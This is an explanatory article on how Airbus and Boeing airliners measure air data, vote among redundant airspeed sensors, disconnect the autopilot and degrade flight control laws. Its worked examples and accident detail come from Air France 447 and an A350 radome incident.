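# How airliners react to inconsistent air data: autopilot disconnection and flight control law degradation

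## How does an airliner measure its motion through the air, and what uses the measurements?

Air data are the quantities an aircraft derives from the air around it. The main ones are airspeed, Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), pressure altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Pilots and flight computers need these figures continuously because the forces on a wing depend on the air flowing over it, not on the aircraft's speed over the ground. Airliners carry several sets of sensors, and onboard computers compare their readings.

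When the sets disagree, the computers may reject one of them, hold an old value, turn off some automatic functions and leave the flying to the pilots, or keep using a wrong reading. Such faults triggered the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, the sudden dives of Qantas 72 in 2008 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

The Airbus A330 is a good example. After Air France 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic, France's civil aviation accident investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), published their *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The report describes the A330's air data system component by component.

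### Pressure, speed and angle

An airliner has no direct way of sensing its airspeed. It measures two pressures and computes the speed from them. A pitot probe, a tube that faces forward, brings the oncoming air to rest and senses its total pressure (Pt). Ports on the side of the fuselage sense static pressure (Ps), the pressure of the undisturbed air outside. The faster the aircraft flies, the further total pressure rises above static. Below the speed of sound the relation is

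Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

where M is the Mach number. The ratio is about 1.52 at Mach 0.8 and only about 1.06 at Mach 0.3.

Calibrated airspeed, the speed that pilots mostly fly by, is calculated from the difference between total and static pressure. It equals true airspeed, the aircraft's actual speed through the air, at sea level on a standard day, but is lower in thin air. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an aircraft has a true airspeed of 461 knots and a calibrated airspeed of 272 knots. Calibrated airspeed is more useful for handling because lift depends on roughly the same pressure difference. Static pressure alone gives altitude. True airspeed requires both pressures and the air temperature, which another heated probe measures.

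Airliners usually measure angle of attack with a vane, a small pivoting fin on the side of the nose that lines up with the local airflow. A transducer on the shaft measures the vane's angle, and a computer corrects it for the way the fuselage deflects the air. A vane works only in a reasonably strong airflow. On the A330, the system treats all three angles of attack as invalid if all three calibrated airspeeds are below 60 knots, mainly to prevent spurious warnings, according to the BEA. A severe enough pressure fault can therefore invalidate the angle-of-attack readings even when the vanes are working properly.

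The angle matters because it determines whether the wing stalls. For level flight at a given altitude the BEA writes the balance between weight and lift as

m·g = K · Ps · Cl · M²

with K a constant for the aircraft and Cl the lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing extracts from a given airflow. If the aircraft slows down, Cl has to rise to keep the product constant; a 10% loss of speed requires about 23% more of it. The pilot or autopilot gets the increase by raising the angle of attack. This works up to a maximum, beyond which the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and the lift coefficient falls as the angle grows. That turning point is the stall. Low speed is the usual road to it, but the criterion is the angle, and a hard enough pull on the controls can reach it at a speed that looks safe.

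High altitude narrows the margin to stall. Static pressure is low there, so the wing works at a higher lift coefficient, and compressibility at high Mach brings on buffet (shaking caused by disturbed airflow) at a smaller angle of attack. The BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009* gives the A330's stall warning threshold as about 10° at Mach 0.3 and about 4° at Mach 0.8. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the aircraft flies only about 1.5° below the threshold. The same margin seems larger when expressed as speed, at around 40 knots, because slowing by 25 knots in cruise adds just one degree of angle of attack, while on approach 5 knots is enough. The A330 did not show its pilots the angle directly, but they could see its effects on the speed scale.

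### From the probes to the systems that use the data

An A330 has three pitot probes and six static pressure sensors. Eight small air data modules turn the pneumatic pressures into electrical signals and send them to three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs). Each ADIRU contains two parts:

- an air data reference (ADR), which computes Mach, airspeed and altitude from the probe measurements;
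- an inertial reference (IR), which supplies attitude and ground speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers.

The captain's probes feed ADR 1, the first officer's feed ADR 2 and the standby probes feed ADR 3. A separate computer controls the heating of each group, so one heating fault does not leave every probe cold. A standby instrument on the panel takes its pressures directly from the standby probes, so it would still work if all three ADRs failed. However, a blocked standby probe corrupts the readings of both this instrument and ADR 3.

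The IR half of an ADIRU uses measurements from the air data half. It subtracts true airspeed from ground speed to get the wind, and it combines the rate of change of altitude with its own measured accelerations to get the vertical speed on the pilots' displays. Bad air data therefore affects both wind and vertical speed, even though they come from the IR.

The BEA lists many systems that use the ADR speeds: the fly-by-wire controls, engine management, flight management and guidance, the ground proximity warning, the slat and flap controls, and the transponder that answers air traffic control radar. The two that most affect what happens when readings disagree are the guidance computers, which run the autopilot, and the flight control computers, which apply the control laws.

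### Autopilot, control law and envelope protection

People often run these three together, partly because a single air data fault can remove all of them within seconds. They are different things.

The autopilot flies the aircraft towards targets such as a heading and an altitude. On the A330 it runs in two Flight Management Guidance and Envelope Computers (FMGECs). These computers also run the autothrust, which sets engine power, and the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer.

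The flight control law is the rule that turns a pilot's stick movement into movement of the control surfaces. The A330's sidesticks send electrical signals to three primary flight control computers (PRIMs) and two secondary ones (SECs), which calculate where each surface should go. The sidesticks have no mechanical link to the wing or tail.

Envelope protection is a part of the control law that stops the aircraft from passing certain limits, whatever the pilot does with the stick. With angle-of-attack protection working, an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If there is then too little thrust to stay level, the aircraft descends with the wing still below the stalling angle.

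The autopilot calculates its own control surface commands and sends them through the PRIMs, and according to the BEA it works independently of the control law in force. A pilot who presses the disconnect button in ordinary cruise therefore takes over an aircraft in normal law, with every protection in place. Conversely, in several earlier pitot incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot while the aircraft stayed in a degraded law. An account of an accident therefore needs to establish separately whether the autopilot disconnected and whether the aircraft lost its stall protection.

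The A330 has four main laws.

| Law | Stick forward or back commands | Stick left or right commands | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Complete: pitch and bank angle, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Fewer: the roll protections stay as in normal law, but the angle-of-attack protection goes |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Fewer: no angle-of-attack protection, and roll control is direct |
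| Direct | Position of the control surfaces | Position of the control surfaces | None |

Load factor is lift divided by weight, which passengers feel as "g". In steady level flight it is 1. In normal law, pulling the stick back commands more than 1 g, and the computers move the elevators as far as necessary to deliver it. Releasing the stick commands 1 g again, and the aircraft roughly holds its new path. The aircraft responds to the stick in pitch in much the same way in alternate law, which makes the change easy to underestimate, but the limit that kept the aircraft short of a stall is gone. Instead, a synthetic voice calling "STALL, STALL", a cricket-like sound and a light warn the pilot about the angle of attack but do not reduce it.

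In alternate 2 law, the stick moves the ailerons and spoilers directly, so the pilot loses the steady roll-rate response of normal law at the moment of taking over. The abnormal attitudes law applies when the aircraft is already far outside ordinary flight, for example banked beyond 125°. It is a version of alternate 2 with maximum roll authority and no automatic trimming.

### One blocked probe, worked through

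Electrical heating and drain holes keep a pitot probe clear in most conditions, but ice crystals at high altitude can still block it. The crystals bounce off the outside of the aircraft and the nose of the probe, so no visible ice builds up there, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drains can remove the water, they pile up inside and obstruct the oncoming air. The measured total pressure then drops towards static pressure, as it would if the aircraft had almost stopped. When the crystals thin out, the heater clears the tube and the reading recovers, usually after one or two minutes.

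The icing certification standard in force for the A330 covered supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below freezing, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. It did not cover ice crystals. From 1995 Airbus added its own tests that went beyond the regulation, some of them using ice crystals with an assumed diameter of 1 mm. A probe that passed every test could still block in service. The BEA notes that no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions a crew may meet, and that scientists did not know the size and density of crystals in high cloud precisely enough.

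The BEA illustrates the effect of a blockage with the example of an A330-200 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 in a standard atmosphere, with a 30-knot headwind. In this example, the indicated Mach number falls to 0.3.

| Quantity | Real value | Value computed from the iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 kt | 97 kt |
| Altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
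| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 kt | 182 kt |
| Wind | 30 kt headwind | 249 kt tailwind |

Only the total pressure measured by the probe has changed. Static pressure at 35,000 feet is about 238 hectopascals (hPa), and at Mach 0.8 the total pressure should be about 363 hPa. A reading of Mach 0.3 corresponds to a total pressure of about 254 hPa, so the measured pressure has fallen by less than a third. But airspeed is calculated from the difference between total and static pressure, which has dropped from about 125 hPa to about 15 hPa. This gives a computed airspeed of 97 knots.

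Blocked pitot probes also cause an altitude error, even though altitude depends on static pressure and the static ports are clear. In cruise, the A330-200's static ports measure a slightly high pressure because of their position on the fuselage, and the ADR applies a correction that depends on Mach number. A false Mach number leads to the wrong correction, and indicated altitude drops by 300 to 350 feet. The error is only about 80 feet for ADR 3, whose ports are elsewhere, so the three channels can disagree about altitude even if ice has blocked all three pitot probes equally. While the indicated altitude is changing, the displayed vertical speed also changes briefly, although the aircraft's actual vertical speed has not.

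The temperature probe also brings the air to rest, which warms it. The computer uses Mach to work out how much heating to subtract, so a false Mach gives a false temperature for the undisturbed air. In the example, the probe reads about 247 kelvin. The correction gives −54 °C at the true Mach of 0.8, but at the false Mach of 0.3 the computer subtracts far too little and gets −31 °C. It then calculates a true airspeed of 182 knots from the false Mach and temperature.

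The inertial reference still provides the correct ground speed, 431 knots. The computer subtracts the incorrect airspeed, 182 knots, and reports a 249-knot tailwind. The BEA assumed for this example that the temperature probe and the ground speed were unaffected, so these errors all come from the pitot probe.

A less visible effect of bad air data is on the stall warning threshold. The angle of attack that triggers the warning varies with Mach number, and the warning computer uses the highest Mach value it treats as valid, so one good channel is enough to keep the threshold right. If all the channels treated as valid read Mach 0.3 while the aircraft was flying at Mach 0.8, the threshold would rise from about 4° to about 10°, although the wing still needed the lower figure.

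### Redundancy, voting and common-mode failure

Aircraft designers' first defence against a bad reading is redundancy. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that their systems are safe, defines redundancy as having more than one independent means of performing a function. Three air data references (ADRs) with separate probes are an example.

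Aircraft systems still need a rule for choosing among redundant readings, which engineers call voting. One common choice is the median. If two channels read 272 and 270 knots and a third, with an iced probe, reads 97, the median is 270, so the false reading does not pull the result down. The average would be 213 knots, a speed that none of the probes measured. Voting systems usually also reject a reading that strays too far from the others, so that a failed channel is already excluded if another one fails later.

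Suppose ice has blocked two probes, and the three airspeed readings are 272, 100 and 97 knots. The median is 100 knots, and a rule that rejects outliers would discard 272, the only correct reading. Agreement between channels is evidence that they are correct only as long as most channels are healthy, or at least fail in different ways.

The chance of losing several channels at once depends heavily on whether they fail independently or from a shared cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three channels fails once per 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two occur in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or three in a hundred million. If a single cause, such as a cloud of ice crystals, also disables all three together once in 100,000 hours, the combined risk becomes more than 300 times larger. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so a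 fourth probe of the same design would barely change it.

This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several redundant channels fail together, often in the same way. The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. By that definition, three pitot probes in one cloud are much closer to one sensor than to three. Separate wiring, heating control and computers protect against faults in those parts, but all three probes are still exposed to the same air.

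### How much failure the rules allow

No design removes every fault, so certification limits how often a failure may occur based on how serious its consequences are. The FAA sorts failures that affect safety into four classes.

| Class | Effect | Permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work; the crew copes easily | Probable: may happen one or more times in the life of each aircraft |
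| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work, possibly injuries | Remote: unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet of that type |
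| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole fleet |

The conventional limits on probability are around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. The training company Sofema Aviation (2024) also gives the last figure, which comes from a fairly rough calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all systems together was less than one accident in ten million hours, and dividing this among an assumed 100 potentially fatal failure conditions gives 10⁻⁹ for each. Whatever the estimated probability, designers must also assume that any single element may fail on any flight and ensure that the result is not catastrophic.

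Airbus classed a sudden drop in indicated airspeed, a form of inconsistent airspeed, as major. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten operators told Airbus of 16 cruise incidents on A330s and A340s in which water or ice might have obstructed at least two pitot probes. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed, and it kept the classification. The European regulator, EASA, also still rated the events as major in March 2009. A run of incidents across a large fleet does not in itself contradict that rating, because major events are required to be "remote", a probability that allows for several occurrences.

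Severity was harder to judge, and it depended on the pilots. According to the BEA, the "major" rating assumed that crews had a procedure and a training programme for the situation. The FAA's definition of a hazardous failure includes a workload so heavy that the crew "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely". Blocked probes could therefore be rated either major or hazardous, depending on what a crew could be expected to do in the first minute.

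## What does an Airbus do when its airspeed readings disagree?

On an A330, two groups of computers check the airspeeds separately and apply different tests. The three primary flight control computers (PRIMs) determine the control law, and the two guidance computers (FMGECs) determine whether the autopilot, flight director and autothrust are available. A serious disagreement usually affects both groups within seconds, but they recover differently, so a crew can have the autopilot back after a minute and still lack stall protection at landing.

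### How the flight control computers choose a speed

The PRIMs calculate a single "voted" airspeed from the three air data references (ADRs). As the BEA describes it, the logic amounts to four rules:

1. Use the median of the three airspeeds.
2. If one airspeed departs too far from the other two, reject it and use the average of the remaining pair.
3. If the remaining pair then differ too much, reject both and change to alternate 2 law.
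4. Whatever the individual readings are, change to alternate 2 law if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

The BEA gives no figure for "too far" or "too much", so the examples below assume a threshold of 20 knots.

The first three rules compare the probes with one another at a given moment. The 30-knot monitor compares the voted speed with its own value a second earlier, so it can catch some faults that already affect most of the probes. An aircraft can hardly lose 30 knots in a second, because that takes a deceleration of about 1.6 g, several times that of heavy braking on a runway. A violent gust could briefly change the airspeed that quickly, but a sudden drop in the measured pressure is a more likely explanation.

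### Three failures worked through

An A330 might be cruising at about 272 knots, with three accurate airspeed readings that differ by a knot or two, when ice blocks one probe and its reading drops to about 100 knots.

| Situation | ADR 1 | ADR 2 | ADR 3 | Voted speed | Control law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes clear | 272 | 270 | 271 | 271 | Normal |
| One probe blocks | 272 | 270 | 97 | 270, then 271 after the rejection | Normal |
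| Another blocks later | 272 | 250 and falling | Already rejected | 261, then none | Alternate 2 |
| Two block together | 272 | 100 | 97 | 100 | Alternate 2 |

One blocked probe moves the median by one knot. ADR 3's reading is now 173 knots from the closest other reading, so the PRIMs reject it and average the other two. The aircraft's handling does not change. But if the fault were in ADR 1, the captain's speed scale would still show the false speed until someone selected another source.

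When a second probe blocks later, the PRIMs have only two readings to compare. As soon as ADR 2 drops to 250 knots, the 22-knot gap exceeds the assumed threshold. The PRIMs cannot identify the wrong reading from two alone, so they discard both, including the correct 272 knots. The voted speed has fallen by only 10 knots, because averaging halves the error of a single bad reading, so ADR 2 would have to lose more than 60 knots in a second to trip the 30-knot monitor.

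An A330 can lose normal law even if the two blockages don't overlap. The BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) notes that the A350's flight control laws, unlike the A330's, can return to a source that the computers had rejected. Suppose an A330's third probe blocks for a minute and clears, and its second probe blocks ten minutes later. At least two of the three probes are correct at every moment, but the PRIMs have already excluded the third. They are left with one reading of 272 and one that is falling, and they drop out of normal law.

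A single extreme reading cannot be the median, but if two probes block together and their readings are wrong in the same direction, one of those readings becomes the median. Here the voted speed drops by 171 knots, and if this happens within a second or so, the 30-knot monitor changes the law to alternate 2. Without that monitor, the PRIMs would reject the correct reading of 272 knots as the outlier, average the other two and stay in normal law with an airspeed value of 98.5 knots, little more than a third of the real speed.

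The Air France 447 accident began this way. Maintenance messages that the aircraft sent automatically by satellite show that the 30-knot monitor tripped while the PRIMs still treated all three ADRs as valid.

The monitor does not catch every false drop in airspeed. If the readings from two probes both fall by 25 knots every second, they take seven seconds to drop from 271 knots to about 97, and the monitor never trips. Normal law then stays active only if the two false readings remain close to each other as they fall. Ice tends to affect the probes less evenly than that. In the incidents with recordings of both speeds, the standby speed went wrong at different times or in a different pattern from the captain's. Such differences help, because the PRIMs will reject the remaining pair if the two readings drift apart.

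### When the autopilot and flight director drop out

The guidance computers take their speed from individual ADRs rather than using the PRIMs' voted speed. By default, the first uses ADR 1 and the second uses ADR 2, and each compares the values with those from the other channels. According to the BEA, a guidance computer needs at least two ADRs and two inertial references that it treats as valid. It can reject one outlying ADR without losing any function. If the remaining two disagree, it rejects both and can no longer guide the aircraft.

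The autopilot also depends on the inertial references, so it would disconnect if two of them failed, even if all three airspeed readings were correct.

If only one guidance computer drops out, the aircraft loses little. Both flight directors show the orders from the other computer, and control of the autothrust transfers to it automatically. The autopilot disconnects only if the failed computer was running it. If both drop out, the effects are:

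- The autopilot disconnects, with a red warning and a repeated sound that Airbus calls the "cavalry charge".
- The flight director bars vanish from both pilots' displays and a red flag replaces them.
- The autothrust disconnects and the engines hold their last thrust.

Some of the reference speeds on the speed scale also disappear, because the guidance computers calculate them. One of the functions that detect windshear, a sudden change of wind, stops working too.

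The guidance computers have no equivalent of the 30-knot monitor, so they accept two false airspeeds that match each other. Investigators found signs of this when they examined 13 airspeed incidents on A330s and A340s in cruise. The autopilot disconnected by itself in every case, but in two of them the autothrust stayed engaged and the flight directors stayed on the displays. The engines' fan speed, which pilots use to gauge thrust, then swung between 48% and 100%, most likely because the autothrust was responding to false speeds.

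### Thrust lock

On an Airbus, the thrust levers do not move when the autothrust changes the power. In cruise they sit in a fixed notch, and the computer sets the thrust at or below the limit for that notch. If the autothrust failed and the levers immediately controlled the engines, thrust could jump to the limit without any pilot input.

When the autothrust disconnects without a command from the pilots, thrust lock holds thrust at its current value. An amber "THR LK" flashes on the main display and a chime sounds every five seconds. The lock ends when a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses the disconnect button on them.

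The locked thrust is suitable only if it was suitable when the autothrust disconnected. In turbulence, or if the airspeed readings were already going wrong, the autothrust may have just reduced power. Thrust would then stay too low for level flight, and the aircraft would steadily lose speed if the pilot held the nose up to maintain altitude.

Thrust lock was easy to overlook. The autothrust disconnected by itself in ten of the 13 incidents, and in five of those the thrust stayed locked for more than a minute. In each of those five, the warning chimed at least 12 times, but the crew also had other alarms to deal with.

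### What comes back, and what stays lost

A system latches when it stays in a degraded state after the anomaly that caused it has gone. Only some of the A330's reactions latch.

| Function | When the airspeeds disagree | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director | The bars vanish, but its button stays lit | By itself, about one second after two ADRs and two inertial references are valid again |
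| Autopilot | Disconnects | A pilot presses its button once a guidance computer is working again |
| Autothrust | Disconnects and leaves the thrust locked | A pilot ends the lock, and can re-engage the autothrust with its button |
| Normal law, after the 30-knot monitor trips | Changes to alternate 2 | By itself if the voted speed passes a test about ten seconds later; otherwise it stays lost |
| Normal law, after the PRIMs reject all three ADRs | Changes to alternate 2 | It stays lost |
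| Rudder travel limit | Freezes at its last value | With normal law; otherwise it stays frozen until the pilots extend the slats |

Unlike the other systems, the flight director returns without any action by the crew. Its bars disappear when the guidance computers stop working, but the director stays switched on. On Air France 447, the bars came back six times in under four minutes, twice for only a second.

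According to the BEA, the flight director returns in heading and vertical speed modes. In vertical speed mode, its initial target is the aircraft's current climb or descent rate. If the aircraft is climbing steeply when two speeds agree again, the bars direct the pilot to keep climbing steeply. On one of the director's returns on Air France 447, its target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute.

The flight director bars also return whenever two airspeeds agree, even if both are wrong. In seven of the 13 incidents, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while the airspeed problem continued, and two of those crews did so when the two speeds matched but were both wrong. The autopilot can then move the control surfaces too much or too little for the aircraft's real speed. The unreliable airspeed procedure therefore requires pilots to turn off the autopilot, flight directors and autothrust themselves,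 which also stops the bars from reappearing.

### The 50-knot test

When the 30-knot monitor trips, the PRIMs change to alternate 2 law, at first only for a short trial period. They also freeze the limit on rudder travel, which protects the tail from large rudder movements at high speed. The trial appears to last about ten seconds, because the rudder limit alarm comes ten seconds after the monitor trips if the trial fails.

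At the end of this period, the PRIMs compare the voted speed with its value at the start. If the two differ by less than 50 knots, normal law resumes. If not, alternate 2 continues, the rudder limit stays frozen and its alarm sounds. The starting value must be the speed before the drop, because otherwise a probe stuck at 97 knots would show no change and pass the test.

Three versions of the same event show how the test works:

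- The voted speed falls from 272 to 97 knots and is back at 265 when the period ends. The difference is 7 knots, so normal law returns.
- The voted speed is still 97 knots when the period ends. The difference is 175 knots, and alternate 2 stays in force even if the ice melts a minute later.
- A partial blockage takes the voted speed from 272 to 232 knots in one second, and it remains there. The drop trips the monitor, but the difference of 40 knots passes the test. Normal law returns with an airspeed that is 40 knots too low.

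The test works much better for a gust or a brief glitch than for ice, because a blocked probe usually takes one or two minutes to clear, and the trial period ends long before then. This fits the incident record. In 12 of the 13 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, and in the other the change to alternate law was temporary.

There is a reasonable case for latching, because a cloud that has blocked the probes once may do so again, and an aircraft that kept switching between laws would keep changing how it responds in roll while a pilot was flying it by hand. But after a fault that lasted only a minute, an airliner in the middle of an ocean may have to fly for hours without angle-of-attack protection, even though all three probes are working again.

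### An Airbus that does not latch

The A350 compares five sources of airspeed. It stays in normal law when at least three are valid and changes to alternate law when only two are. The autopilot and autothrust remain available in both cases. If a rejected source becomes valid again, the control laws can resume using it.

An Air France A350 was flying back to Osaka with a radar fault in May 2023 when its radome, the nose cone that covers the weather radar, collapsed. An earlier bird strike had very probably damaged it. For the next two hours, the disturbed airflow disrupted the readings from the probes behind the radome. Times listed by the BEA show that the aircraft was in alternate law for three separate periods.

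| Alternate law began | Pilots' display went back to a recovered source | Normal law returned |
|---|---|---|
| 03:21:26 | 03:25:04 | 03:25:14 |
| 03:25:43 | 03:38:39 | 03:38:49 |
| 05:02:11 | 05:03:46 | 05:03:56 |

Each time, the A350 regained normal law and its protections ten seconds after the source returned. At 03:25 and 05:02, it lost them much faster, within a second of a source disappearing from the display.

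The pilots found the changes hard to follow. They noticed the switch to alternate law only once during the flight. They were surprised to see at 03:50 that the aircraft was in normal law, because their manual wrongly stated that the control laws would not use a rejected source again. The four experienced pilots landed safely, and the BEA does not suggest that the switching itself put the aircraft in danger. Still, the episode supports one argument for latching, which is that pilots can more easily keep track of a law that changes only once.

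### Why give up protection at all?

Envelope protection can overrule the pilot. If its data is false, angle-of-attack protection can push the nose down in normal flight, and the pilot may not be able to stop it with the stick. This happened on Qantas 72, where the angle-of-attack data was false. Removing a protection when its inputs look unreliable prevents that kind of accident.

It is less obvious why an airspeed fault should remove stall protection, since the vanes that measure angle of attack may be working normally. One probable reason is that the correct angle-of-attack limit, like the stall warning threshold, depends on Mach number. The warning threshold is 10° at low speed and 4° in cruise. If the protection used 10° in cruise, it would act much too late, and if it used 4° at all speeds, it would push the nose down on an ordinary approach, where the wing needs a larger angle.

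When no Mach value is valid, the computer uses the stall warning threshold for speeds below Mach 0.3, according to the BEA. Airbus chose this threshold to reduce false alarms, but it makes the warning come later than it should at cruise speed.

Airspeed also affects ordinary handling. The force from a control surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so an elevator would have to move about eight times as far at 97 knots as at 272 knots to have the same effect. A control law that adjusted its commands to a false reading of 97 knots when the aircraft was flying at 272 could move the surfaces far too much.

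The A330 deals with this in a variant called alternate 2B, which applies when the PRIMs have rejected all three ADRs. Some pitch control settings then stop varying with speed and stay at their values for the maximum speed, 330 knots with the flaps and slats retracted. This favours small surface movements, and in most conditions the aircraft handles much as it does in normal law. At abnormally low speeds, though, its response to the stick can become unusual. The only explicit sign of this variant on the pilots' display is a small red "SPD LIM" flag beside the speed scale.

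The A350 incident is a mild example of what can happen when automation stays engaged on bad data. As the flaps extended at 05:02, the speed that the autopilot and autothrust were using dropped by about 20 knots in a few seconds. The two systems raised the engine power and lowered the nose, as they would for a real loss of speed. The crew disconnected both and flew the rest of the approach by hand.

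### The cost to the crew

Degrading the controls protects the aircraft from a false reading, but it makes the aircraft harder to fly while both pilots are working out which speed indication, if any, to trust. Within seconds, one of them has to take over from the autopilot, set the thrust by hand and adjust to direct roll control, without stall protection. In alternate 2, the only protection certain to remain is the limit on load factor.

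The alerts give limited help with that. The A330's central warning display, the ECAM, has seven lines for messages. It shows the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and the change of control law, which are consequences of the fault. A message identifying the cause, "NAV ADR DISAGREE", appears only after the PRIMs have rejected one ADR and then detected that the other two disagree. If the 30-knot monitor trips first, the message does not appear at that point. On Air France 447, it appeared about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

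The logic can therefore work as designed and still leave the crew unsure what has failed. The aircraft stays controllable, and the computers stop using the suspect airspeeds. But safety still depends on the pilot quickly recognizing that the airspeed readings are the problem and keeping pitch and thrust near their previous values.

### Boeing's three modes

The Boeing 777 and 787, which are also fly-by-wire, have three flight control modes. In normal mode, the flight control computers provide the full control laws and protections. If the computers lose the air or inertial data that normal mode needs, they change to secondary mode, which uses simpler laws without envelope protection. In direct mode, the pilots' inputs bypass those laws and go straight to the electronics that drive the control surfaces. Pilots can also select direct mode with a switch.

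The Boeing 777 and 787 respond broadly as the A330 does, turning off functions and leaving more to the pilots when the data become too poor. However, their autopilot works only in normal mode, so a change to secondary mode removes the autopilot and the protections together. An A330 crew may be able to re-engage the autopilot in alternate law.

Boeing's protections also let the pilot override them. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or an excessive bank angle, but a pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can go past the limit. Unlike Airbus's protections in normal law, they therefore cannot guarantee that the wing will not stall, but the pilot can overpower them if they act on a false reading.

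## What happened on Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected?

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 02:00 UTC on 1 June 2009 it was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with the autopilot and autothrust engaged. Two minutes later, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot in the right seat was flying, and a more experienced co-pilot took the captain's seat to monitor. At about 02:08 they turned 12° left, probably to avoid weather on their radar, and chose to slow from Mach 0.82 to Mach 0.80.

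The autothrust cut the engines' fan speed from 100% to 84% in eight seconds to slow the aircraft. Level flight needed about 95%, but ice crystals blocked the pitot probes before the autothrust could restore the power. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, and the aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone on board.

### How the three speeds failed

The flight recorder stored only the speeds on the captain's display and the standby instrument. The BEA worked out the rest from the guidance computers' memories and the aircraft's maintenance messages, so the history of ADR 2 has gaps.

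| Source | Speed fell | Speed correct again |
|---|---|---|
| ADR 2 | Between 02:10:03.5 and 02:10:05 | By 02:10:46 at the latest, and probably for a time before that |
| ADR 1 | At 02:10:04 for less than a second, then again at about 02:10:08 | About 02:10:36 |
| ADR 3 and standby instrument | From 02:10:07 to 02:10:10, then again at 02:10:14 | About 02:11:07 |

ADR 1's first drop was very short but overlapped with the drop in ADR 2. The second guidance computer, which was running the autopilot, rejected both channels, and the autopilot disconnected. The drop in two of the three readings also triggered the 30-knot monitor, which changed the control law from normal to alternate 2B. That law remained active until impact.

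The first guidance computer kept working for about three more seconds. When ADR 3 dropped as well, the autothrust disconnected and the flight director bars disappeared. Thrust lock then held the engines at 84%, which the autothrust had set just to slow the aircraft by a few knots.

### The climb

As the autopilot disconnected, a sideways gust rolled the aircraft to the right. According to the BEA's chronology of the flight data, the bank reached 8.4° within two seconds, with the stick still in neutral. The nose had also dropped from 1.8° nose-up to level. The false Mach number lowered the altitude shown on the right-hand display by about 330 feet, so the pilot flying may have thought he was losing height.

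The pilot flying took over and moved the stick left and back. For about ten seconds he made roll inputs almost from stop to stop, while holding the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back. The nose rose to 11°, and the aircraft began to climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The BEA regards the first pull as an understandable reaction to surprise, but found no certain explanation for why he kept pulling.

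An airliner at that altitude has too little spare thrust for such a climb, so it loses speed as it gains height. If an aircraft flying at a true airspeed of 461 knots climbs 2,500 feet with thrust equal to drag, it slows to about 395 knots. In a standard atmosphere, its calibrated airspeed falls from 272 to about 218 knots. The captain's display on Air France 447 showed 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb, when its reading recovered near 37,000 feet. The pilots ended the thrust lock at 02:10:23, when the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute.

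At 02:10:16, the monitoring pilot announced that they had lost the speed readings and began reading out the warning messages. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. According to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), the flying pilot lowered the nose and the rate of climb fell to 700 feet per minute, but the aircraft did not start to descend.

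At 02:10:49, 44 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the situation was still recoverable. The nose was just over 6° up, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was slightly less than 5°. ADR 1 and ADR 2 were both working again.

But the flying pilot could not see the recovered speed. His colleague had just switched the right-hand display from ADR 2 to ADR 3, apparently to give him a valid reading. ADR 2 was about to recover, while ADR 3 would remain wrong for about another 20 seconds. In all, the captain's display showed a false speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right-hand display for up to 61 seconds.

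The control law did not return to normal when the airspeed readings recovered, because the flight control computers had rejected all three ADRs. The aircraft therefore remained without angle-of-attack protection even after two of the ADRs were correct. This flight is the clearest example of the main danger of latching. However, the BEA did not simulate an earlier return to normal law, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented the accident.

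### The stall

The stall warning began sounding continuously at 02:10:51, near 37,500 feet, with the angle of attack at about 6°. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. Two seconds later the aircraft started to vibrate, probably from buffet. By 02:10:57 the vibration had probably reached the level that Airbus test pilots later judged strong enough to deter a pilot from pulling up further.

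The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, where its angle of attack reached 16°. It then began to fall with its nose still up and its engines close to full power. The horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which the control law trims automatically, moved from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

When the captain returned to the cockpit at 02:11:42, the aircraft was at roughly 35,000 feet, close to its altitude when he left, but was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. No one on the flight ever identified the stall aloud.

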